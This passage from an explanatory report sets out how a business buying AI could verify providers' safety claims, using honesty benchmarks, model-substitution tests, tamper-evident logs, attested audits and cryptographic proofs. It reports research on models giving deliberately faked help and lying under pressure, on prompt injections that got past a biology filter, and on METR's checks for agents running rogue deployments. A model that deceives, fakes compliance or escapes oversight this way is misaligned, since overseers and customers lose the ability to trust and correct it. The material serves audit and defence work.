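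More seriously, a model can stay within xAI's limit and still be dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", and research gives some support to doubts about how far the score generalises. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often nine models responded to harmful requests with deliberately faked help. It found no significant correlation with how often they lied on MASK (−0.27), though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared MASK scores with success at playing a hidden impostor in a game, and found that GPT-5, which scored high on honesty, was about average as an impostor. Skill at deceiving in a game isn't the same as a tendency to lie, but it matters if a model ever has a reason to deceive.

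MASK may be more relevant to the insurer's ordinary business than to catastrophic risk. A claims manager who instructs the model to tell a policyholder that storm damage is excluded, when it isn't, puts much the same pressure on it as a MASK prompt does. A limit of one lie in two is far too loose for that use. A model could lie 49% of the time and still pass, and the officer would not accept that rate from a claims handler.

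### How the limit disappeared

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the limit in a document that the company said complied with California's SB 53. The test changed before the limit did. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. It sets this beside 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as on the original test, so the comparison may mix two different tests. The card has no MASK result at all for the mode in which several Grok agents work together, because the test's instructions interfered with theirs.

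xAI's current *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June and contains neither the MASK limit nor any other numerical limit. xAI now bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* accordingly calls the honesty result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The rate of dishonest answers was 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, a variant that no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

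There is a serious argument for that change. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a MASK example to show how hard it is to tell whether a model means to deceive or is following an instruction to play a deceptive character. But Ren and colleagues had already tried to exclude clear role-play when they wrote the questions. The rate fell from 49% to under 1% in three model generations, and a customer can't tell how much of the fall came from honesty and how much from grading. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 1.90% for the next model. Five days after publishing the card, xAI listed MASK among several results it had corrected, but didn't give the earlier figure.

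### Tests that cannot be published

The 2025 framework's second numerical limit required xAI's models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI has good reason to keep that test private. A list of the questions that specialists consider obstacles to building a weapon would show an attacker what to work on, and correct answers would help even more. A realistic hacking test may also contain working attacks on unfixed flaws.

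The public tests in this field are safer to release partly because they measure dangerous abilities less directly. WMDP, which xAI uses, has multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge as a proxy for the ability to use it. Grok 4.1 scored 87% on the biology questions, compared with 61% for human experts, but xAI set no limit for that score. An outsider could repeat WMDP, but not the biology test for which xAI did set a limit.

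An outsider also can't easily tell whether xAI met the private limit. The Grok 4.1 card reports that the filter on incoming questions missed 3% of restricted biology requests, but 20% when the request included a prompt injection, which is text written to trick the filter. The framework leaves unclear whether the limit covered such attacks. If it did, and the model itself answered most of the requests that got through, xAI would have exceeded the limit.

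### Running the test yourself

To check a MASK result, the officer's engineers would download the public questions and code and send the prompts through the interface the insurer plans to buy. Each example needs four to six replies, so the whole test requires 4,000 to 6,000 replies, plus grading by the judge model. An insurer can easily afford this, and outside researchers do it routinely. For example, *Lies We Can See* reran the public test on 12 models.

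The engineers would also have to match xAI's settings. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), for instance, used the original code but replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini. Near the limit, such a change could determine whether a model passes. Because xAI's 2025 cards don't name the judge, an insurer that measured 52% for Grok 4.1 Thinking would not have shown that xAI had made an error. A measurement near 72% for Grok Code Fast 1 would have confirmed a failure under almost any reasonable settings.

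Of the five claims, the officer could therefore check precision and much of testing, but only for this limit. xAI gave an exact number, though not exact settings. Repeating the test every month might also reveal that xAI had dropped the honesty instruction. That would be some evidence about safeguards, but the test would show nothing about the filters for weapons or hacking. It also measures whichever model answers the insurer that day, which may not be the one xAI tested.

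A buyer who reran MASK could catch a badly wrong published figure, but not a run that xAI never published. xAI did admit in the Grok 4.1 model card that its earlier refusal results had mistakenly covered only the English prompts in a test meant to span several languages. That test was internal, so no customer could have found the error by rerunning it.

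## Checking which model answered a customer's request

An insurer that reran MASK would be measuring whichever model answered its requests. Its software normally requests a model by name and the reply also names a model, so its engineers can compare the two. In February 2026, OpenAI sent some customers' requests to an older model, and the name in the reply revealed the switch. That same month, Google put a new model behind an existing product name, a change that comparing names would not have revealed.

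### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI rerouted risky requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a weaker model, according to its help page for developers, *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but it could also catch legitimate work, as Astra's checks could.

Customers who read the documentation could therefore know that rerouting happened, but they could less easily tell when their own requests were rerouted. At first, only the newest test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notification, and OpenAI promised to add notifications to its other coding products within days. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* pasted what appears to be an OpenAI notice that also describes these notifications as planned.

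On 12 February, a week after the release, a subscriber described the rerouting in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. The model had worked normally that morning but became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the response listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". In a later comment, the subscriber apparently reported that the rerouting had returned despite an identity check that was supposed to restore access. This is one user's account, but it fits OpenAI's statement that the answering model would be visible in request logs.

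The rerouting was reasonable, because a request that looks like an attack should go to a model that is less capable of hacking. But whenever the safeguard reroutes a request, the claim that the named model answered it is false. The officer therefore can't insist that the named model always answer, but she needs to know when it didn't. Otherwise, an insurer that had spent months checking how one model interprets its policy exclusions would be paying claims based on answers from a model it had never tested.

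The model name in the reply is only the provider's claim, and a dishonest provider could program its servers to return whatever name the customer requested. It is still better evidence than a system card, because software produces it for every response without anyone having to decide to disclose it. In February, the log was accurate while most of OpenAI's products displayed no notice.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the company's current practice for its specialised hacking models. A customer whose traffic looks suspicious may temporarily lose access to the model, and the API (the interface that the customer's software uses) then returns an error with the code "cyber_policy". According to the same page, some model names are aliases, general labels that OpenAI points at a particular model. The model behind an alias can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved, so two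 customers who type the same name may get different models. The insurer's engineers should request a dated version wherever the provider offers one.

### A new model inside Deep Think

Also on 12 February, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for much longer. Google AI Ultra subscribers got it immediately, and selected businesses could apply to use it through the API. The launch announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and did not mention any safety evaluation.

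Critics compared this score with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. A fairer comparison is with the earlier preview of Deep Think, which scored 45.1% while spending 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The new score was still nearly double the preview's.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), then in force, required a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher recounts that when The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*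 summarises Google's corrected position: the framework had not required new tests, but the company had done some anyway and would share them shortly.

On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. A later Google DeepMind product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists the 84.6% result under the new model's name. Google's first answer about which model its customers were using was therefore wrong, or at best badly misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, but this does little to excuse that answer, because the framework's rule was written for exactly such later versions.

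Google DeepMind published the safety results with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), describes a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. The model reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", its term for capability thresholds. In hacking, it reached the alert threshold, an early-warning level that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached. However, Deep Think mode performed considerably worse at hacking than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of computation.

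The old evaluation did not describe the new model. The new model's average score on a set of AI research tasks, scaled against human performance, was 1.27, up from 1.04. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances) that no other model had solved consistently.

Whether Google broke its framework depends on when it ran these tests, and the card does not give the dates. The framework called for an assessment but did not call for Google to publish it on launch day. A full evaluation across five risk areas takes time, so Google had probably started before 12 February, but the officer would be guessing. Google's argument that it needed no new assessment is weak, because a jump from 45% to 85% is hard to call anything but a material increase in performance.

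That argument would be easier to make today, because the April 2026 revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds a second condition. Google must believe that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. The 2025 text included a similar idea only as the reason for the rule. Customers have no way to check what Google believed, as they could with a benchmark score.

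The same model can perform very differently at low and high effort, which is one reason the identity claim covers settings too. Noam Brown of OpenAI made this point when people still thought, wrongly, that Deep Think ran on the old model. He argued that the critics were focused on the wrong issue. Anyone could already get more out of Gemini 3 Pro by building software around it that used more computation on each question, so companies should test their models with high computation in the first place. Mowshowitz answered that making it easy to use more computation also gives malicious users access to more capability.

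### What the customer's own records show

For every request it sends, the insurer can log the employee, the prompt, the time, the model requested, the reply, the model named in the reply, and any refusal or error. Business accounts generally also include a record of administrative changes, such as new users and access keys. An automatic alert for replies that name a different model from the one requested costs almost nothing. It would have caught the rerouting of 12 February at the first affected request, but nothing in the Deep Think case.

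But nearly all of these records describe the insurer's conduct, not the provider's. The part of the February log that the subscriber posted included an identifier, timestamps, a status, an error field and the model's name, but no reason for the switch, so the subscriber had to guess. A "cyber_policy" error is similarly limited. It shows that some check was triggered, but only OpenAI has records of the trigger level, whether the check was running the week before, and which other accounts were exempt.

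A month without errors is even harder to interpret, because either nobody sent anything suspicious or the filter was off. The officer could have her engineers send a few requests that should trigger the filter, but she would want written permission first. OpenAI may suspend access after too much suspicious activity, and may suspend the whole organisation if the customer has not given each user a separate identifier.

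Privacy terms reduce the evidence further. Claims files contain medical reports, so the insurer has good reason to ask for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep the text of prompts and replies after answering. OpenAI applies additional checks to individual requests from such customers, presumably because it can't look for patterns in stored text later. The safeguards on the insurer's account would then differ from the standard ones, so tests of the standard ones would be only partial evidence about that account.

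Suppose the officer learns in December that a filter failed for two weeks in August. Under zero retention, the provider has no copy of the insurer's August requests, so the only records are those the insurer kept. If the insurer kept everything, it is storing the medical details it wanted to keep out of storage. If it deleted the text and kept only the request numbers, times, model names and error codes, it could prove a disclosed rerouting to a weaker model, but it couldn't judge whether that model's answers were any good.

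### Comparing two sets of answers

If the officer doesn't trust the model name in the reply, she can check the text of the replies. A language model usually gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. But a model produces some wordings more often than others, and this pattern shows up across a few hundred answers.

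Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the suspect service and to a trusted reference copy of the model. The similarity of two answers to one prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character, or the same token (a word or piece of a word). Leaving aside a scaling factor, the distance between the two services is then:

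distance = A + B − 2C

The distance between the two sets of answers is A + B − 2C, where A is the average similarity between two reference answers, B is the average between two answers from the service, and C is the average between one of each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If A is 12 matching positions, B is 14 and C is 11, the distance is 4. To find out whether chance could produce a distance that large, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference copy alone and measured the distance between each pair.

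The test used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia snippet, and compared ten answers per prompt from each of the two models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. The alterations were text watermarks and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money.

Customers often receive plain text rather than tokens, which makes small alterations harder to detect. The test still detected a swap to a different model every time, except within the Llama family, where it detected swaps between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. This exception matters because a provider that wanted to save money would probably choose a cheaper model from the same family.

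In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints, each a single company's service for one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights, or model files, that Meta had published. These were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

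The results are old and may not describe those services now. They also don't prove deception, because a wrongly implemented setting can change a model's output. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the output. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, and the researchers report that they shared nothing with any provider, including Together, before publication.

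### The missing reference copy

Researchers could test Llama against a trusted copy because Meta publishes its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, so a buyer has no such copy to compare with the model she is buying. Unless the provider cooperates in supplying cryptographic proof, she has to find a substitute for a trusted copy.

If a buyer goes through a reseller, the developer's official service can be the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test that uses five probe questions and 250 requests to the reseller, and compares the answers with stored fingerprints from a trusted endpoint. The test detected complete substitution at high rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and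 GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from OpenAI's own. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples it compares.

A buyer who deals directly with the developer can save a few hundred of the model's answers on the day she signs and compare later ones with them. A business that had Deep Think before February could probably have detected Google's new model this way, without knowing what it was. But the saved answers can't show that the model on the first day was the one described in the system card. A contract can require notice of model changes, and the buyer could then use the comparison to spot unannounced ones.

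Regular testing also produces false alarms. An insurer that runs a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. At a 1% rate the chance falls to about 11%, but the test will miss more real changes.

Even a correct alarm doesn't always mean that the provider used a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that one audit flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time, but also flagged a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort in 61% of trials. It flagged a slight change of temperature, the setting for how random the answers are, only 8% of the time. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to ask the provider for an explanation, but hardly enough to accuse it of wrongdoing.

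A provider that expects such tests can try to defeat them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several methods, including randomised substitution, in which the provider replaces the model for only some requests, and benchmark evasion, in which it treats test questions differently from ordinary ones. The officer can make evasion harder by writing test prompts that look like real claims and mixing them into normal traffic. Outside auditors often have less control than she does. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see only a fixed user interface after the fact and can't choose the prompts or inspect internal logs.

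### Looking for a few diverted requests

Partial substitution is much harder to detect than a complete swap. Suppose a provider diverts a random 1% of requests to another model. If the insurer checks 300 replies, the chance that at least one came from the other model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the test only works if the insurer can tell which replies came from the other model.

Suppose a detector flags 70% of replies from the wrong model and 5% of replies from the right one. On average, three of the 300 replies come from the wrong model, and the detector flags two of them, along with about 15 of the other 297. An honest provider would have produced about 15 flags, and the number of false flags commonly varies by about four in either direction. The engineers have almost certainly collected a diverted reply, but they can't tell from 17 flags that anything is wrong.

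The table shows how many checks this imaginary detector would need for an 80% chance of detecting the excess, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share of requests diverted | Chance that 300 checks include at least one | Checks needed to notice the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | About 700,000 |
| 1% | 95% | About 7,200 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | About 90 |

Detecting a diversion a tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times as many checks. Recent research has concentrated on larger diversions, which are easier to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature, and it allows for differences in how honest providers run the same model. Its false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that diverted 10% of requests.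 This is progress, since competing tests that made the same allowances could not detect a 10% diversion with 200 requests. But the experiments used Qwen and Gemma models, whose weights are public, so the insurer could not simply repeat them on GPT-6 Astra.

All these calculations assume that the provider diverts requests at random, but a safeguard targets particular accounts or requests. In February OpenAI was applying its checks largely to whole accounts and planned to move to individual requests in most cases. If a provider diverts 1% of its traffic account by account, one customer in a hundred may get the wrong model every time while the rest never do. That customer could detect the diversion with a few hundred checks if it had saved earlier answers for comparison. If the provider instead diverts individual requests that resemble hacking, an insurer could send thousands of test questions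 about storm damage without any being diverted.

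## Logs and test results that cannot be altered unnoticed

A diversion that all outside tests miss should still appear in the provider's own telemetry, the automatic records of which model answered a request and which filters checked it. But the provider keeps those records, so a customer who asks for them after a dispute begins can't tell whether someone edited them first. A tamper-evident log cheaply reveals such edits but solves few other verification problems.

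### A chain of hashes

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns data of any size, from a line of text to a whole model file, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same data always produce the same hash, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

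In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Suppose a provider's hacking filter was off for two weeks in August and the log recorded this. In September, someone at the provider changes "off" to "on" in the second entry. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

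| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Record after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 August: filter on | 7c1e | 1 August: filter on | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9 August: filter off | a94b | 9 August: filter on | e370 |
| 3 | 23 August: filter on | 52d0 | 23 August: filter on | 1f86 |

The third record is the same in both versions, but its hash changes because it is computed partly from the second hash. If the insurer's risk officer saved the hash 52d0 on 23 August, she can ask for the three records in December and recompute the chain. If she gets 1f86 instead, she knows that something has changed.

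If nobody outside the provider saved 52d0, the provider can recompute the chain after the edit and present a log with no visible flaw. The provider therefore has to send the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as its customers, an auditor or a timestamping service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud. CloudTrail's hashes let customers detect changes only if they trust Amazon as the operator, an assumption that fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

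The provider also has to hand over the hash promptly. If it does so only once a day, it can still rewrite that day's entries first. It could also keep two chains and show one to the insurer and the other to a regulator. Apple forbids the public logs of website certificates that it accepts from presenting conflicting versions to different parties. An AI provider's customers could check for conflicting versions by comparing the hashes they had received.

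### One record among a million

The officer would need all the later records to check one entry in a long chain, and those records might concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The provider hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash is left. This hash, called the root, is the only one the provider has to give to an outsider.

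With four records, the proof that the first is in the tree consists of the second record's hash and the combined hash of the third and fourth. The officer hashes the first record, combines the result with these two hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The officer can check it without seeing anyone else's records.

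These methods are old and need little computing power. Haber and Stornetta linked timestamps by hashing in 1991, as *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) recounts. That paper's software, built for small devices, handled more than 130,000 log entries a second in under 5 MB of memory. Certificate Transparency, the system behind the website logs, now protects billions of certificates with Merkle trees, according to *Right to History* (2026). It also uses consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. An AI provider would therefore find it hard to justify not keeping such a log on grounds of cost.

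### A test that neither side can interfere with

A log doesn't prevent a provider from recording a made-up test score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running the test on a machine that neither the provider nor the auditor can tamper with, and having the machine sign the result.

The test runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that even the operating system can't read the environment's memory, and that the usual debugging tools don't work inside it. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. This signed hash is the hardware attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of software they have inspected.

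An audit of this kind proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The protected environment starts, creates a fresh encryption key and attests that the key is its own.
3. The provider checks the attestation and sends its model in encrypted form. The auditor sends the test the same way.
4. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall score.
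5. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, a second protected environment checks the model's hash and shuts down if it differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and its score.

The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the provider the questions. Outsiders could not repeat xAI's secret biology test because the questions are dangerous, but an auditor could run such a test this way with its own secret questions. The sixth step would also give the insurer much stronger evidence of the model's identity than a model name in a reply or a statistical comparison of answers.

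The design accounts for outsiders who intercept or forge messages, and for people with physical access or administrator rights, who could be the provider's own staff. It assumes that the hardware's maker, Amazon in the prototype, is honest. Researchers have published weaknesses in several kinds of protected hardware, and these matter more when the party under suspicion owns the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different makers' hardware so that each party can rely on the result from a maker it trusts. That makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely, since a flaw in any one product could expose the model or the test questions.

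The design doesn't cover denial of service, so a provider that disliked a score could presumably block it from reaching the public log. The provider would have trouble hiding this from the auditor, who has to resend the questions for every run and would notice the missing result.

### What the prototype could run

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers stored the model's weights at only four bits each so that it would fit into memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (answering multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarizing news articles), and ToxicChat (testing whether a model gives toxic replies).

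| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Unprotected, four processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Unprotected graphics chip (GPU), higher precision | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the protected setup cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Protection a little more than doubled the price, and most of the remaining gap arose because Nitro Enclaves required the model to run on ordinary processors instead of a GPU. The paper gives an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for the unprotected processors.

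Delay would be a bigger obstacle than cost for a serious hacking test, in which a model may work for hours on each task. If the test generated ten million tokens, one protected machine would take about 63 days and cost $580, while the GPU would finish in 14 hours for $12. An auditor could split the work among many machines, but each would need enough memory to hold the model.

Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. NVIDIA now supplies such chips for a service that Apple runs, so the prototype's speed is a poor guide to what is possible in late 2026. Model size is a harder problem. The prototype's model has eight billion parameters, whereas Anthropic puts the largest current models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. A model of that size needs several GPUs, and according to Schnabl and colleagues, the protection could not yet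 cover more than one in 2025.

They offer a partial way around this, in which the protected environment shrinks a large model and attests that the smaller version came from it. The provider can then serve the full model based on an audit of the small one. Before accepting this, the officer would need evidence that the two models behave alike, because the attestation proves only where the small one came from. The 7.5-point gap in MMLU accuracy suggests that they may not, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

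### Mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without asking the customer to trust a chip maker. It first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights. It then expresses the model's calculation as a set of equations and proves that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and satisfy the equations. A false calculation would almost certainly fail the random checks in the proof, so the customer doesn't have to repeat the calculation. The weights also stay secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to benchmarks, so that a developer could prove a score without releasing the model.

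Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys proof systems as of November and reports that one takes close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In the paper's own test of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, proving the layer took 249 times as long as running it.

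Proving times are falling fast. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumed a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove the finished answer all at once. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 86 tokens a minute for a version of Google's Gemma 3, though that version has only 270 million parameters. Proving time may grow more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found that, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the operations its proofs cover took only 8.3 times as long to prove for a model 104 times larger.

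The highest speed in the survey comes from Attestable, a startup not founded by the Cambridge group behind *Attestable Audits*. It reports proving 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one GPU. Even Gemma 4 is much smaller than the leading models. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an August analysis by the consultancy noze, lists the system's limits. It handled at most 16,000 tokens of context, against 256,000 for the model itself, and rounded the main multiplications to whole numbers. Attestable had also not named its proof system, so a customer's cryptographers could not work out how hard its proofs would be to forge.

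A provider could commit to each calculation as it runs and prove only those that the customer later picks, so the insurer wouldn't need a proof of every reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for a 7-billion-parameter model, a full proof took 388 seconds, but committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds. The paper's own method checks only sampled paths through the calculation, which is far faster than a full proof but gives weaker assurance.

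Full proofs on demand would make partial substitution much easier to catch than statistical tests do, because a genuine reply would never raise a false alarm. If the provider had diverted even one of 300 randomly chosen requests, the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. The officer could also demand a proof for a single suspicious reply, which would help against a provider that diverts only certain kinds of request.

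A buyer would have to compare the fingerprint in each proof with that of the tested model. A valid proof shows that the provider ran the model it committed to, but not that the model is any good. Xia and colleagues note that a provider can choose weights that keep a model's official size but make most of its calculation trivial, and the proof will still be valid.

### Attestation in everyday use

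Apple already uses hardware attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it. To be approved, a server must attest that it is running software listed in a public append-only log. Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if an update came out, so that researchers could inspect it.

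The most useful feature for the insurer would be that the device checks the server before it sends any data, so a mismatch stops the request. A business could similarly have its software refuse to send a claims file unless the server attested to the agreed model and filters. In the February rerouting, by contrast, the customer learned of the change from the log only after the older model had answered.

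In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or careless vendor could not defeat it alone. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. It still uses human checks and has commissioned an outside examination of its controls over server setup.

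Apple built all this to protect privacy, but the officer needs something different. The system lets a device confirm which software will handle a request, but it doesn't require anyone to set a capability threshold or test for hacking ability. Apple also designed the servers to keep no user data after replying and to have no general-purpose logging. With this design, a provider that watches accounts for signs of misuse would have to run that monitoring inside the protected software or weaken its privacy promise.

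Other companies' schemes give customers less to check. According to noze, Google's Private AI Compute compares its servers' attestations with internal reference values, so Google does the checking. In 2025, Anthropic published a scheme that releases decryption keys only to machines running approved software, but called it an early sketch.

### An intact record can still mislead

These methods can show whether anyone has changed a record since its hash or signature was published. They provide much less evidence that the log contains every relevant event or that each entry was true when it was made.

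If the officer's saved hash matches the three August records, she knows that they are the original entries. But the chain would look just as good if the filter had failed for a day in July and nobody had logged it. If the provider has promised an entry every hour, she can spot a missing one. The provider could also give the insurer a signed receipt with each reply, and the officer could later demand proof that the matching record was in the log. That would work only for the insurer's own requests, so she still couldn't tell whether other customers' records were missing.

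Entries that were false when first written are harder to catch, because a hash only shows whether an entry has changed since it was hashed. Logging software might copy the word "on" from a settings file after the filter had crashed. Someone might also write a false record from the start, and METR has investigated an incident that involved falsified records.

Hardware attestation can show that the filter's code was part of the software that started, but not that the filter works. If the trigger level is a setting that staff can change later and the attestation doesn't cover it, they could set it so high that the filter blocks nothing, and the attestation would still be valid. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues want unannounced inspections as well as logs and attestation for AAL-4.

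An unaltered score can also come from a poor test. In the prototype, the protected model scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% if the researchers left out replies that their software couldn't read. The unprotected model at higher precision scored 58.9%, while Meta had reported 66.7% after showing the model five worked examples. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference between those last two scores to prompting. If a safety framework had set its threshold at 60%, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the prompt, and the hardware would have signed either score. A hacking test would have the same problem if the auditor didn't know how to draw out the model's full ability.

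### What a provider could tell its customers

A provider could publish much of the evidence that the officer lacks without revealing prompts, weights or the details of its filters. The table lists four items and how much of each exists in late 2026.

| Published evidence | What stays secret | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model identity with every reply: a hash of the model and its settings | Weights and internal instructions | Prototypes; Apple's devices check server software in a similar way |
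| Safeguard version: a hash of each filter and its trigger level | How the filter works and where the trigger is set | Research prototypes |
| Times when a filter was off, in a tamper-evident log | Prompts and technical causes | The logging method is in wide use for website certificates |
| Attested test scores | Test questions and weights | A prototype with an eight-billion-parameter model |

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that records which policy the provider applied to each request, but it has no public service that customers could use to check the records. Ordinary business services offer customers even less evidence. On Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models from several companies, customers have to turn on logging of their own requests. According to noze, that log proves that a request took place, but not which weights answered it.

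The third item would help most in verifying the safeguards claim, and it needs no protected hardware. Providers can fairly object that announcing a filter outage would tell attackers when to strike. To avoid this, a provider could publish a hash of the filter's status every hour and reveal the records a month later, when the fault is fixed. Customers would then check the records against the hashes they already held. The provider would have to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash the words "filter on" and "filter off" and see which one matched.

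An hourly log would contain 8,760 records a year. In a Merkle tree of that size, the proof for any one hour takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

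## METR's two investigations inside AI companies

An intact log can still contain false entries, and outsiders usually have to go inside a company to detect them. METR, the research organisation that counted twelve safety frameworks in 2025, did this twice in 2026. In the spring it carried out a planned assessment of AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks) at four companies. In the summer it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. Both times METR saw evidence that customers could not have obtained, and the companies could keep some of it from the public.

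### A planned assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The procedure had five steps:

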